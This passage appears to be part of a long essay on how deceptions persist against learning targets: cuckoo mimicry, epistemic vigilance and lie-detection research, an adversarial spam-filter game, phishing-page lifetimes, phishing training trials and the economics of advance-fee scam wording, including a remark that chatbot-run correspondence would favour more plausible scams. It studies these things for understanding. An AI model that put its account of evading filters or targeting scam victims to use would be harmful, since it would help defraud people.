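Even if hosts accept any chick, the cuckoo still needs them to feed it enough. Davies and his colleagues put single blackbird or song thrush chicks, as heavy as a young cuckoo, into reed warbler nests, and the warblers brought them less food than they bring a cuckoo. When a loudspeaker beside the nest played either the cuckoo's rapid begging call or the calls of a whole brood of reed warblers, the warblers fed the substitute chicks as much as they would a cuckoo. The cuckoo has only one mouth to show, and it makes up for this by sounding like several chicks.

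Some hosts do reject chicks. In *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection*, Langmore, Hunt and Kilner report that superb fairy-wrens in Australia, which rarely detect the eggs of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, abandoned 40% of the nests that held a lone chick of this species. They abandoned every nest that held a lone chick of the shining bronze-cuckoo, which uses fairy-wrens only occasionally, but never deserted their own broods. In New Caledonia, a small songbird called the fan-tailed gerygone threw out the shining bronze-cuckoo chick within a day in all 15 cases that *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system* describes.

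These cases show that the argument about imprinting doesn't apply to every host. *Ejecting chick cheats* points out that the argument assumes hosts must learn what their young look like, so first-time breeders cannot reject a parasite, but in many species first-year breeders often reject one. A host born able to recognise its chicks would not risk imprinting on the wrong one. Kilner suggested to *The Independent* that lifespan also matters, because birds in northern Europe have few chances to breed and so to learn what their young look like, while Australian birds live much longer.

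Once hosts reject chicks, cuckoo chicks come under the same pressure as cuckoo eggs. *The coevolutionary arms race between Horsfield's Bronze-Cuckoos and Superb Fairy-wrens* (2010) reviews the evidence that bronze-cuckoo chicks came to resemble fairy-wren chicks in response to rejection.

### Unequal stakes

Davies distinguishes two kinds of explanation for why hosts don't win. One is that cuckoos may have found some hosts too recently for a defence to spread. For example, the brown-headed cowbird, a North American brood parasite, has long laid its eggs in the nests of grassland and scrub birds, but reached many forest birds only when people cleared the woods. The older hosts reject its eggs more often, and among them rejection is most common where a cowbird chick does the most harm. The newer hosts show no such pattern.

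Other hosts may accept cuckoo eggs permanently, because defending against them would do more harm than good. The Cape bulbul in South Africa accepts the Jacobin cuckoo's plain white egg among its own spotted ones, and National Geographic's *Staying out of the arms race, or when evolution goes “meh”* describes research by Oliver Krüger that gives this explanation. The spread of rejection can also make cuckoos rarer. Once they fall below the threshold, rejecting their eggs is no longer worthwhile, and the population can settle with some birds that reject and others that accept.

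In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Dawkins and Krebs argued more generally that a lineage under strong selection may evolve faster than one under weak selection. They called this the life-dinner principle because a rabbit runs for its life while a fox runs only for its dinner, so rabbits should tend to stay ahead. Dawkins later added the rare-enemy effect, in which animals evolve little defence against an enemy that most of them never meet.

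McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, built a mathematical model to see which of the two matters more. In their model, a prey animal dies either in an attack or from some other cause, and a predator that catches too little is more likely to die. Selection is stronger on the prey only if

b < (a × p)² × (predators ÷ prey) × (m₁ ÷ m₂)

where b is how sensitive predators are to hunger, a is how often each predator attacks, p is the share of attacks that succeed, and m₁ and m₂ are the rates at which predators and prey die from other causes. Suppose that a is 1, p is one half, and m₁ and m₂ are equal. With as many predators as prey, b has to be below 0.25. With a hundred prey to each predator, it has to be below 0.0025. So the life-dinner principle holds when other things are equal, but a rare enemy can easily reverse it. (If attacks and hunger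 were the only causes of death, selection on the two sides would be equally strong.)

Both principles favour the cuckoo over the warbler, whereas for foxes and rabbits they favour opposite sides. Every cuckoo alive had to get past a host as an egg and as a chick, while most warblers never meet a cuckoo egg. At a parasitism rate of 6%, a warbler with no defence keeps an average of 3.76 eggs per nest. A perfect defence with no drawbacks would raise this by about 5%, to 3.94. If cuckoo eggs always got past the host, instead of 81% of the time, 23% more of them would survive this stage. Selection on the cuckoo is therefore several times stronger, and hosts can stay behind indefinitely even though a better defence would help them.

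### Adapting to hosts without tracking what they know

Cuckoo eggs fit what different hosts can detect. Common cuckoos that specialise in hosts which reject odd eggs lay eggs that match the host's fairly well, while those that specialise in the dunnock, which rejects nothing, lay a speckled brown egg among plain blue ones. Selection is enough to explain this, because cuckoos with badly matched eggs left fewer descendants where hosts rejected them. This is feedback adaptation over many generations, with the results stored in the cuckoos' genes. It doesn't need a model of what the host knows, whereas step 5 of the numbered argument is the claim that fitting signals to a target's knowledge takes such a model.

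A cuckoo lays the same kind of egg whatever a particular host has learned, even though a warbler that has just seen a cuckoo is far more likely to reject it. The cuckoo finch provides a clearer test. A female that could compare her egg with a prinia's clutch would do much better by choosing nests where the eggs had a similar signature, but Dixit and colleagues note that cuckoo finches lay without regard to the match.

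Some parasites adjust within their own lifetimes. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* reports that when researchers move a newly hatched Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo from a fairy-wren's nest to a thornbill's, its begging call gradually changes from resembling a fairy-wren chick's to resembling a thornbill chick's. The chick may simply keep the calls that bring more food. *Video evidence that cuckoos farm their hosts by ejecting nestlings* reports that a common cuckoo threw seven chicks out of a redstart's nest in under a minute. The redstarts built another nest, and eight days after the attack it contained a cuckoo egg. If the same female laid that egg, she was responding to the stage the nest had reached, and nothing suggests that she took account of what the redstarts knew about her.

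So a deception can last against targets that learn and evolve, even if no deceiver tracks what any target knows. But it takes many failures. A common cuckoo lays about eight eggs a season and loses one or two at the rate British reed warblers reject them. She learns nothing from the loss. The deception improves only if other cuckoos lay slightly different eggs, more of those eggs survive, and the cuckoos' daughters inherit the difference. That requires a population large enough to absorb the failures and varied enough to include better eggs. A single deceiver that is ruined the first time a target catches it has neither the numbers nor the variation to improve this way.

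Cuckoos that specialise in reed warblers often live in small local groups, which can die out by chance even when their mimicry is good. Thorogood and Davies add that if cuckoos became more numerous after a good winter, the warblers would quickly step up their defences, which could help drive a local group extinct. Selection also cannot prepare a lineage for a defence it has not yet met. When a shining bronze-cuckoo lays in a fairy-wren's nest, its chick faces hosts that already recognise intruders, and so far the species has no way to fool them.

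## How people guard against being misinformed

People depend on one another for much of what they know, but the interests of speaker and listener rarely match exactly. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans therefore have mental mechanisms for judging what others tell them, and that these probably evolved along with the ability to communicate.

Sperber and colleagues argue that listeners want true and useful information, while speakers want to produce some effect in the listener and do best to say whatever will produce it, true or false. If listeners lost by listening, on average, they would stop, and speakers would then gain nothing by speaking. Since people still talk to each other, listeners must gain on average. If a listener gains 1 by believing a true claim and loses 3 by believing a false one, believing everything is worthwhile only when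 more than three claims in four are true. This condition has the same form as the predator's decision about ringed snakes. Sperber and colleagues think vigilance keeps communication worthwhile by filtering out some false claims and by leaving speakers fewer occasions to benefit from lying.

People can be vigilant in this sense and still trust each other a great deal. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust each other not to collide, but they also watch where others are going, mostly without realizing it, and pay more attention when someone looks absent-minded or aggressive.

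### What people check

A reliable speaker has to know the facts and be willing to share them. Both conditions vary with the subject and the situation, so you might trust a friend's opinion of Japanese prints, but less when she is selling one. Judging every speaker this finely takes effort, so people also rely on general impressions, which they form quickly. Sperber and colleagues cite an experiment by Willis and Todorov (2006) in which people rated the trustworthiness of faces. Ratings after a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. This shows that people look for signs of trustworthiness at once, but not that they read them correctly. Michaelian (2013), who disputes much of the theory of epistemic vigilance, notes in *The Evolution of Testimony* that people tend to trust baby-faced strangers more, for no apparent good reason.

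Knowing what a speaker stands to gain is more useful than studying his face. Suppose a used car is as likely to be good as bad, and an honest mechanic recommends nine in ten good cars and one in ten bad ones. His recommendation raises the chance that the car is good from 50% to 90%. Now suppose there is an even chance that he is on commission and recommends every car. The same recommendation raises the chance to only 63%, and if the buyer is certain about the commission, the chance stays at 50%. The buyer can discount the recommendation without detecting a lie, so the mechanic has to hide his commission to get past this kind of vigilance, and lying more smoothly won't help.

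Listeners also compare a claim with what they already believe. Nobody can check a claim against everything they know, but Sperber and colleagues propose that understanding it brings some related beliefs to mind, and the listener may notice that it contradicts them. Suppose you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is 22. You also know that medical training takes many years, so either Lucy is wrong or Gil isn't a doctor. If you have little confidence in Lucy, you reject what she says. If you were only guessing that Gil is a doctor, you change your mind. If you trust Lucy and are also confident that Gil is a doctor, you have to stop and think.

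A speaker who expects disbelief can offer reasons. In another of their examples, Andy remarks that Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend, and Barbara replies that Steve has been paying a lot of visits to New York lately. Andy might not have believed her if she had just said that Steve has a girlfriend, but he can work out that conclusion for himself. Sperber and Mercier argue that the main function of reasoning is to let speakers persuade vigilant listeners and let listeners accept only good arguments. This would explain why people mostly look for reasons that support their own side. When people disagree, others will find the weak points in their arguments, but a group that already agrees tends to become more extreme. Arguments are also useful to deceivers. If Barbara knew that Steve goes to New York to see his dentist, she could make the same true remark and let Andy draw the false conclusion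 himself.

People also check claims collectively. In a small group whose members know each other and gossip freely, a person's reputation depends partly on how they behave. In a large group, many people accept a reputation only because others do, and ten people repeating one rumour provide no more evidence than the first. Repetition also adds errors, so a story that each person passes on correctly 95% of the time survives ten tellings intact only about 60% of the time. Institutions can do better because they organise the checking. For example, examiners certify doctors, opposing lawyers question witnesses, and scientists review each other's papers before publication. Sperber and colleagues warn that such procedures can be inadequate or corrupt.

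To guard against lies, a listener has to grasp that the speaker believes one thing and wants the listener to believe another. Mascaro and Sperber told children that a puppet always lied. Three-year-olds tended to believe the puppet anyway, while children of four and over concluded that the opposite of what it said was true. The theory therefore requires the target to model another mind, but a deceiver that did not model the target's mind could still succeed if its signals gave the target no reason for suspicion.

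### Whether understanding a claim means believing it

The theory assumes that people can understand a claim without believing it. Descartes held this view in the 17th century, while Spinoza thought that people believe whatever they understand and reject some of it afterwards. *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) compares Spinoza's view to a library that puts tags only on fiction. Until the librarian has read and tagged a new novel, it looks like non-fiction. If the mind works like this, interrupting people just after they learn that a claim is false should leave them believing it.

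Gilbert and colleagues told 35 students that they would be learning words of the Hopi language. A screen showed sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor", usually followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials a tone sounded just after this word, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. The students later had to say which sentences had been true. Without a tone, they correctly identified 55% of the true sentences and 55% of the false ones. With a tone, they identified 58% of the true sentences but only 35% of the false ones, and they mistook 33% of the false ones for true, up from 21%. When students misjudged sentences they had never seen, they called them false more often than true, so a habit of guessing "true" when in doubt doesn't easily explain the result.

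Marsh and Yang (2017) describe a later experiment by Gilbert and others in which participants played a judge and read crime reports with true statements in black and false ones in red. *Belief*, an essay on how people form beliefs, reports that readers who were also doing something else gave longer sentences when the false details made the crime seem worse and shorter ones when they made it seem less serious. If understanding a statement always meant believing it, a deceiver could get past vigilance just by keeping the target busy, without knowing what the target knew.

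Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, objected to the Hopi sentences. If you learn that a twyrin is not a doctor, you still know almost nothing about it, but if you learn that a man does not own a television, you can form a picture of him. Hasson and colleagues showed 20 students faces with statements about each person, marked true or false, and interrupted some trials with a tone. When students could infer little from a statement being false, as with "this person drinks tea for breakfast", the result was the same as Gilbert and colleagues'. When they could infer more, the interruption made no difference.

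They then tested belief more directly. Sixteen students read a statement, such as that a person thinks things turn out for the best, and then had to decide quickly whether a string of letters was an English word. On average, they recognised a related word, here "optimist", in 626 milliseconds if the statement was labelled true, 721 if it was labelled false, and 698 if they did not yet know which it was. If people automatically believed what they read, they should have been as quick with the unlabelled statements as with the true ones. Both samples were small, but other researchers have also found limits to Gilbert's result. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the Hopi experiment with statements about the real world. People again mistook false statements for true ones more often than the reverse when the statements were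 plausible, but the opposite happened when they were implausible.

Part of the apparent belief may come from the test itself. Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes versus Spinoza*, found the bias towards "true" when people had to choose between true and false, but not when they could say they were undecided. Street and Kingstone (2016) report the same for people under mental load. They argue that load leaves people unsure, and that those who have to guess use whatever the context suggests. This explanation fits the Hopi experiment less well, since students there could answer that they had received no information about a sentence. It also doesn't obviously account for the crime reports, where the false details affected the length of a prison sentence and not just an answer of true or false. Distraction probably helps a deceiver, but mostly with plausible claims that the target has no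 particular reason to think about.

### Three kinds of listener

Vigilance can also affect what a listener takes a speaker to mean. *Pragmatics and Epistemic Vigilance* (Mazzarella, 2015) discusses three interpretive strategies that Sperber distinguished in 1994. A naive optimist assumes that the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and accepts the first interpretation that seems relevant enough. A cautious optimist allows that the speaker may be mistaken about what the listener knows or cares about, and looks for an interpretation the speaker could have thought was relevant to the listener. A listener with what Sperber calls sophisticated understanding also allows for deceit, and looks for an interpretation the speaker could have thought would seem relevant to the listener.

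In Sperber's example, Carol and John are a couple at a party. Their babysitter usually leaves at midnight, but Carol has arranged for her to stay until one. Carol doesn't know that John has heard about this. At half past eleven she is bored and says "It's late", hoping he will think they have to get back for the babysitter.

A naively optimistic John knows that the babysitter isn't leaving, so he assumes Carol means something else, perhaps that they will miss the last train. A cautiously optimistic John also looks for another meaning, because Carol made the arrangement and so can't believe that the babysitter is about to go. Only a sophisticated John realizes that Carol wants him to believe something she knows is false. The first two misunderstand her and don't notice that she tried to deceive them. They may even take her home to catch the train. Trust can therefore hide failed lies as well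 as let successful ones through, and a speaker whose failed lies go unnoticed keeps her reputation.

If the lie is to succeed as she planned it, Carol has more to get right as John becomes more sophisticated:

| How John listens | What has to be true for him to accept Carol's false meaning |
|---|---|
| Naive optimism | The babysitter comes to mind first, and he doesn't know about the new arrangement |
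| Cautious optimism | He also thinks that Carol could believe the babysitter is leaving at midnight |
| Sophisticated understanding | He also sees no reason to think that Carol wants to mislead him |

To plan for all of this, Carol would need to track what John knows, what he thinks she knows, and whether he suspects her. This supports step 5 of the argument, but only for someone who has to deceive a particular listener with a particular lie. The conditions in the table concern John's beliefs, and they can hold without Carol thinking about them. If a thousand bored partners said "It's late" tonight, many of the listeners would know of no special arrangement and suspect nothing. A fraudster who writes to thousands of parents relies on reaching some who are similarly uninformed and unsuspecting.

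Sperber thought that optimism, even naive optimism, works well enough in much everyday talk, where people know each other and mean well, and that listeners turn to the sophisticated strategy when the simpler ones fail. Mazzarella thinks that listeners may instead start by monitoring a speaker's competence and good will, and then trust the speaker if they find no reason for doubt. If Sperber is right, a lie that makes good sense at first hearing might never prompt listeners to use the sophisticated strategy.

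### Poor lie detectors

Most research suggests that people are bad at detecting lies. In a typical experiment, people watch recorded statements by strangers and judge which are lies. Michaelian, citing a survey of this research by Vrij (2008), reports an average accuracy of 54.25%, compared with 50% for guessing. One reason is that liars behave much like everybody else. In a study covering 75 countries, 64% of people said that liars look away. Of 46 studies that checked, five found that liars avert their gaze more than truthful people, six found the opposite and 35 found no relationship. Experience and training barely help, and police officers do not do noticeably better than others.

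Listeners also lean towards belief. Suppose, to fit the 54% figure, that they believe 70% of true statements and 62% of lies. If half of all statements are true, they are right (70 + 38) / 2 = 54% of the time. If nine in ten are true, they are right 67% of the time, and if only one in ten is true, 41%. Levine and his colleagues found this pattern in experiments and called it the veracity effect. Someone who believed everything would be right 90% of the time if nine in ten statements were true. So if lies are rare, and believing a lie is about as bad as doubting a truth, people this poor at detecting lies do better to believe everything.

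Levine proposes that people detect lies a few points better than chance because a small number of liars are transparent. If nearly every student scores about 55 on a test of 100 true-or-false questions, perhaps each has learned a tenth of the material, or perhaps everybody knows the answers to the same ten easy questions and guesses the rest. The second explanation fits better if scores hardly differ between students. Similarly, a 2006 meta-analysis of lie-detection experiments by Bond and DePaulo found that speakers differ more in how honest they seem than listeners differ in skill. With the invented figures above, about one lie in nine would have to be transparent. Levine's truth-default theory, which builds on such findings, holds that people presume honesty and start to doubt only when something prompts them to.

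Sperber and colleagues ask how people could recognise a prompt to be vigilant if they were not already watching for one. Michaelian replies that people following a conversation already pay enough attention to notice when a speaker suddenly becomes very nervous. On his account, vigilance is deliberate and occasional. It is quite reliable once it starts, but it explains only a small part of why communication works.

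In the example with a gain of 1 from believing a truth and a loss of 3 from believing a lie, a listener who believes everything needs at least 75% of claims to be true to break even. A listener who believes 70% of truths and 62% of lies needs about 73%, so detecting lies could help very little. If vigilance is only lie detection, it can't be what keeps communication worthwhile.

Michaelian's alternative is that people are mostly honest, because lying has drawbacks for the liar. It can ruin a reputation and cause guilt, and it takes mental effort, since liars have to invent a consistent story and suppress the truth while watching both themselves and the listener. Surveys suggest that most people lie rarely and a few lie a lot, though Michaelian admits that this evidence is limited. He also infers that lies must be rare from the fact that communication survives although people can barely detect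 them. This inference works only if vigilance doesn't sustain communication in some other way, which Sperber and colleagues think it does.

Much of the disagreement is about which discoveries of lies to count. Michaelian sets aside lies that people discover later through physical evidence or other people, because he is interested in detection at the moment of speaking. But his own account depends on later discovery, since a liar can't lose a reputation if nobody finds out. Later discovery also matters more for how long a deception can last. The study of recalled lies that Junger and colleagues cited suggests that vigilance seldom stops a lie as it is told, but vigilance may still stop the liar from using the same lie many times.

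The experiments also remove most of what Sperber and colleagues think people use to guard against being misinformed. Viewers watching a recording of a stranger learn little about his record or what he stands to gain, and they can't question him or phone somebody who knows him. Michaelian has an answer to part of this, as research on close relationships hasn't found that people are much better at detecting lies by people they know. But that research still concerns detecting lies from behaviour, which the used-car buyer didn't need to do.

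The drawbacks of lying that Michaelian lists apply to people who lie face to face. Someone who writes a fraudulent letter can invent the story once and send it to a million people, without having to control his voice or answer awkward questions. If people are honest mainly because of those drawbacks, honesty should be least dependable in written messages from strangers.

### Believing too little

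Unlike Levine, Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people err more by rejecting true claims than by believing false ones. One reason to take this seriously is that mistaken distrust could last longer than mistaken belief. Somebody who acts on a false claim often finds out, while somebody who ignores good advice may never learn what it would have brought. *Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way in the Battle With Disinformation*, a review of psychological experiments, also argues that people are not gullible, because the mind can reject false information spontaneously.

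This appears to contradict the lean towards belief in lie-detection experiments, but the two findings may concern different kinds of claim. Viewers of a recorded stranger usually have no prior opinion to weigh against what he says, while people who hear that they are wrong about something they care about do. Vorms and colleagues found both patterns in one experiment, with errors towards belief for plausible statements and towards disbelief for implausible ones. On this reading, people's existing beliefs determine which mistake they make, and a deceiver gains most by agreeing with them.

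### Which deceptions vigilance should stop

Vigilance should work best against a claim that matters to the target, conflicts with something the target knows, and is easy to check, especially if the speaker has an obvious motive to deceive. The friend-in-need message meets most of these conditions. If targets rang their child to check, the fraudster would have to change the story or find other targets.

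People scrutinize claims much less when little is at stake. Sperber and colleagues give the example of a radio comment about a sport you neither know nor care about. You are unlikely to try to work out whether it is true, and if you had to guess, you might well guess that it is. A false claim like this can circulate for years because nobody loses enough to investigate it. A deceiver gains little from any one listener this way, but may gain more if many listeners each give up something small.

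Other claims are hard to check even when a great deal depends on them. People often know an expert or a religious leader only by a reputation that they can't test. Sperber and colleagues suggest that when such a figure says something that clashes with his followers' other beliefs, they may decide that they haven't fully understood it, because rejecting it would mean doubting him. They then rely on him or his interpreters to explain it, and the contradiction that should have exposed the claim doesn't weaken his authority. Followers may also value a belief because it marks them as members of the group, in which case evidence against it has little effect.

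A message that fits what people already believe gets past the check on content. It may also increase trust in the speaker, because listeners judge speakers partly by whether their earlier statements seemed right. The used-car buyer's defence of asking about the speaker's motive still works, since a flatterer may have an obvious one, but the buyer has to think of asking.

A fixed exploit can last in all of these cases because the target never gets the evidence that step 1 of the numbered argument relies on, so the deceiver does not need to know who suspects what.

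## Why spam and phishing persist against filters and warned users

Email fraud persists in conditions that should make it hard for a fixed exploit to work. Many of the claims are easy to check, banks and newspapers have warned about them for years, and the sender has an obvious motive to lie. Yet the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, up from 859,532 in 2024, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. Reported losses rose by 26% to $20.877 billion, and Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) ranks phishing and spoofing first, with 191,561 complaints. In phishing, the sender poses as someone the target trusts in order to get a password or other private information.

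The FBI's report for 2025 was its first with a section on AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* puts AI-related fraud at 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses, or about 4% of all losses. These totals include faked audio and video, so AI-written phishing emails account for only part of them. But the count depends on victims noticing that AI was involved, and the reader of a well-written email usually can't tell whether AI wrote it.

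A spam or phishing message has to get past both a filter and a person. The filter is a program that sorts mail before anybody reads it and can retrain every day on the latest messages, while the person learns slowly and is busy with other things. The numbered argument therefore works much better for the filter than for the person.

### The game between filter and spammer

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treat spam filtering as a game. The filter moves first. From messages already labelled as spam or legitimate, it learns how often each feature, such as a particular word, appears in each kind. It then gives every new message a score:

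score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + the sum over all features of log [P(feature | spam) / P(feature | legitimate)]

The filter blocks a message if its score is above a threshold, which depends on the harm each kind of mistake does. In the experiments, the filter gains 1 for each message it sorts correctly and loses 1 for each spam message it lets through, but it loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for blocking a legitimate one. With a loss of 10, blocking is worthwhile only if the odds of spam are above (1 + 10) / (1 + 1), or 5.5 to 1, a probability of about 85%. With a loss of 1,000, the probability has to be above 99.8%. The filter therefore lets through a lot of mail that is probably spam, like a predator that leaves ringed snakes alone because one of them might be venomous.

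The spammer moves second and can change a message's features. Each change has a cost, partly because a heavily altered message no longer sells the product. Dalvi and colleagues set the gain from getting a message through at 20 and, in most versions of the game, the cost of a change at 1. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the score below the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than 20 in total. If a message scores 6 above the threshold and each change lowers the score by 0.5, the disguise costs 12 and leaves a gain of 8. If the message scored 12 above the threshold, the disguise would cost 24, so the spammer would leave it unchanged.

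Dalvi and colleagues tested a filter against a spammer who adapts to it, using 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. With a loss of 10 for blocking legitimate mail, the filter missed 94 of the spam messages in their original form and all 481 after the spammer changed them. The filter could still recognise the old spam as well as before, but the spammer had adapted the new messages to what it had learned. Methods for updating a filter as mail gradually changes don't solve this, because they assume that the changes are unrelated to the filter.

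In the third move, the filter accounts for the spammer's disguises. When a message looks innocent, the filter identifies the spam messages for which this message would have been the easiest disguise, and counts their probability as evidence of spam. This reduced missed spam messages from 481 to 93, and the filter no longer blocked any legitimate ones. In a version of the game that allowed the spammer a different kind of change, the old filter missed 408 and the new one 164.

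The spammer in this game tracks what the target knows. Dalvi and colleagues assume that both sides know each other's gains and costs, and that the spammer knows exactly what the filter has learned. They acknowledge that this is unlikely in practice. A real spammer could also arrive at a disguise through feedback adaptation, like the fraudster with ten wordings. So the game supports step 4 of the numbered argument, that a deception has to change to keep fooling a target that learns. It doesn't support step 5, because Dalvi and colleagues assume the spammer's knowledge of the filter and don't test whether the spammer needs it.

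When Dalvi and colleagues had a spammer and a filter play repeatedly, the game never settled, and in the simplest version the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Once spam copies a feature of legitimate mail, the filter stops counting that feature as a sign of legitimate mail, so the spammer drops it. Later spam rarely contains the feature, and the filter starts counting it as a sign of legitimate mail again. A filter that learns only from recent mail can therefore lose what it learned about an old disguise, and the spammer can use that disguise again. The researchers expected that people would always have to step in, since real adversaries are resourceful and unpredictable, and which side is ahead at any moment depends on how fast each adapts.

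### How long a phishing page lasts

A phishing email usually leads to a web page that imitates a real company's. Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Sunrise to Sunset*, studied such pages with help from a large financial services company that phishers often impersonate. Many of the fake pages load images or other files from the real company's servers, or send victims on to its real site, so the company's records show who visited them. Between October 2018 and September 2019, the researchers recorded about 4.8 million visits from people they could identify as the company's customers. They estimate that this method covered 39% of the known fake sites that impersonated the company.

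The average phishing attack lasted only 21 hours from its first victim to its last. Anti-phishing services detected it about nine hours after the first victim arrived. By then, 63% of the people whose accounts the attackers later misused had visited the page. Browsers then started to warn visitors. Two hours after detection, a visit to the page was less than half as likely to lead to a misused account as before, and after seven hours it was less than a tenth as likely.

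The defences adapt quickly, but mostly by identifying particular pages as dangerous. A new page starts without a warning, and phishers can set one up cheaply with ready-made kits. Losing a page affects a phisher much as losing an egg affects a cuckoo species. The page is gone after a day, but the story that brought people to it, perhaps that there is a problem with their account, can bring others to the next one.

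The attacks also varied widely around the average, with the largest tenth drawing 89% of the victims. The campaign with the most visits stayed up for 259 days and averaged about 560 identified customers a day, while another drew nearly 50,000 in a single day. Staying up longer evidently helps a phisher, but a fast campaign can also do well.

At least 7.4% of the identified visitors later suffered a fraudulent transaction, on average about five days after visiting the page. This delay matters for step 1 of the numbered argument because a customer who notices a strange payment on Friday may not connect it with an email from the previous Sunday, and so may not learn which message to distrust.

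### What training achieves

Many employers try to speed up learning by sending staff fake phishing emails and showing a lesson to anyone who clicks the link. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a trial of this with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a healthcare organisation in California. The organisation randomly assigned employees to five groups and sent each employee one fake email a month for eight months in 2023. In four groups, employees who clicked saw a lesson, which was either a page to read or an interactive exercise, and either general or about the email they had just fallen for. Those who clicked in the fifth group saw only an error message.

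The trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. The choice of email made far more difference, since 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password and 30.8% on one about vacation policy. In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked. By the eighth, 56% had clicked at least once and 25.9% at least twice, usually in response to different stories. Clicking is a loose measure of being deceived, because some people would have stopped before typing in a password. But the share of employees who had clicked rose steadily, so someone who ignores one fake email may well fall for a later one.

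Employees who had recently completed the organisation's compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had completed it long before. Ho and colleagues also review studies in which people scored better on security quizzes just after training but had lost the improvement four or five months later, or after a month in one study. An earlier trial by Lain and colleagues, with 14,000 employees over 15 months, found that employees who received lessons after clicking failed slightly more often than those who did not.

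The effect was small partly because few people took the lessons seriously. Over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who had completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later than those who had left one unfinished, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues think this can't be the whole explanation, because employees who finished the pages of text did no better than those who didn't. But an interactive exercise takes more patience to finish than a page with a button at the bottom, so it may select for careful people more strongly.

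Another reason is that only employees who clicked saw a lesson, about one in ten in a typical month. The rest got no practice in spotting the stories that would fool them later. The lessons probably have some effect, but one too small and short-lived to stop a phisher who has several stories to try.

### Why an implausible story can pay

In one old email fraud, a stranger offers a generous share of a fortune for help moving it out of Nigeria, then asks anyone who agrees for a series of advance payments. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that nearly everyone with basic experience of the internet knows about this fraud. So it's strange that the senders don't at least change the country. Herley's (2012) *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* found that 51% of such emails catalogued on one website gave Nigeria as the source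 of the money and another 34% gave some other West African country.

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explains this by what happens after the first email. Sending it costs almost nothing, but everybody who replies takes up the scammer's time, often over many messages. Let d be the share of people who would eventually pay, G the net gain from each of them, and C the cost of a conversation with somebody who backs out. Talking to everyone is profitable only when

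d > C / (G + C)

The predator's attack threshold also applies here, but the deceiver now faces the uncertain choice. If one person in a hundred would pay, the gain from each payer has to be at least 99 times the loss from each wasted conversation for the deceiver to break even. When that loss is close to zero, as with ordinary spam, the sender has no reason to be selective.

To see what this does to the wording, suppose that a scammer writes to a million people, of whom 100 would eventually pay. Each payer is worth $2,000, and each wasted conversation costs $20. (These figures are invented.)

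| | Plausible message | Outlandish message |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from people who will pay | 90 | 40 |
| Replies from people who won't | 50,000 | 500 |
| Gain from payers | $180,000 | $80,000 |
| Cost of wasted conversations | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| Result | loss of $820,000 | profit of $70,000 |

The outlandish message loses more than half of the people who would have paid, but it is still far better for the scammer. People who have heard of the fraud, or who would look it up or ask a friend, delete the email at once. Their vigilance protects them, and it also saves the scammer the trouble of corresponding with them. The scammer doesn't need to know anything about individual recipients, because the recipients sort themselves by what they already know.

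Without this sorting, rare victims are very hard to find. In one of Herley's calculations, 2,000 people in a population of 200 million would pay, and each is worth 100 times the cost of a failed attempt. A scammer who could tell a likely payer from somebody else 90% of the time would make the most profit by catching about 80 of them. Pursuing the other 1,920 would mean attacking so many people who wouldn't pay that the profit would vanish. Herley suggests that defenders could use this by flooding scammers with replies from people who don't intend to pay.

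Herley's explanation fits the facts, but he didn't test it by comparing the profits from different emails. It also assumes that people who reply are easier to exploit than the average person, and he calls them gullible. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, cites research by Ottenheimer, who studied the language of these emails and described the victims as mainly well-educated Westerners, such as professors, doctors, lawyers and bankers. This is evidence against the victims being foolish. It is weaker evidence against Herley's argument, which requires only that people who reply be more likely to pay than those who don't, as a professor who has never heard of the fraud would be.

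Scammers also don't have to understand the argument. Herley thinks attackers are more likely to find the best strategy by trial and error than by analysis, and scammers who attract thousands of useless replies would presumably change their wording or give up. If so, scammers arrived at the outlandish story by adapting to feedback.

An outlandish story is more profitable only when conversations are expensive. If a chatbot could hold them for 20 cents each, the plausible message in the example would earn about $170,000 and the outlandish one about $80,000. Scammers who automate their correspondence should therefore tell more believable stories, and wary people would no longer be protected by the fact that talking to them wastes a scammer's time.

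### Where new victims come from

A scam script that works only on people who haven't seen it before can keep working as long as newcomers arrive quickly enough to replace the people who have learned to recognize it.

Let x be the share of naive targets. Each year a share m of the population leaves, and newcomers who have never met the script take their place. Each year a share k of the naive people learn about it, from the news, from friends or by losing money. The newcomers add m(1 − x) to the naive share, because only those who replace an informed person change it, and learning removes kx. The naive share stops changing when these are equal:

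m(1 − x) = kx, which gives x = m / (m + k)

With m = 0.05 and k = 0.20, the naive share settles at 20%. If everybody starts out naive, it falls to about 39% after five years and 25% after ten, then levels off. At 20%, the 4% of the population who learn each year balance the newcomers.

People also forget. If a share f of the informed become naive again each year, forgetting adds to the naive share in the same way as turnover does:

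x = (m + f) / (m + f + k)

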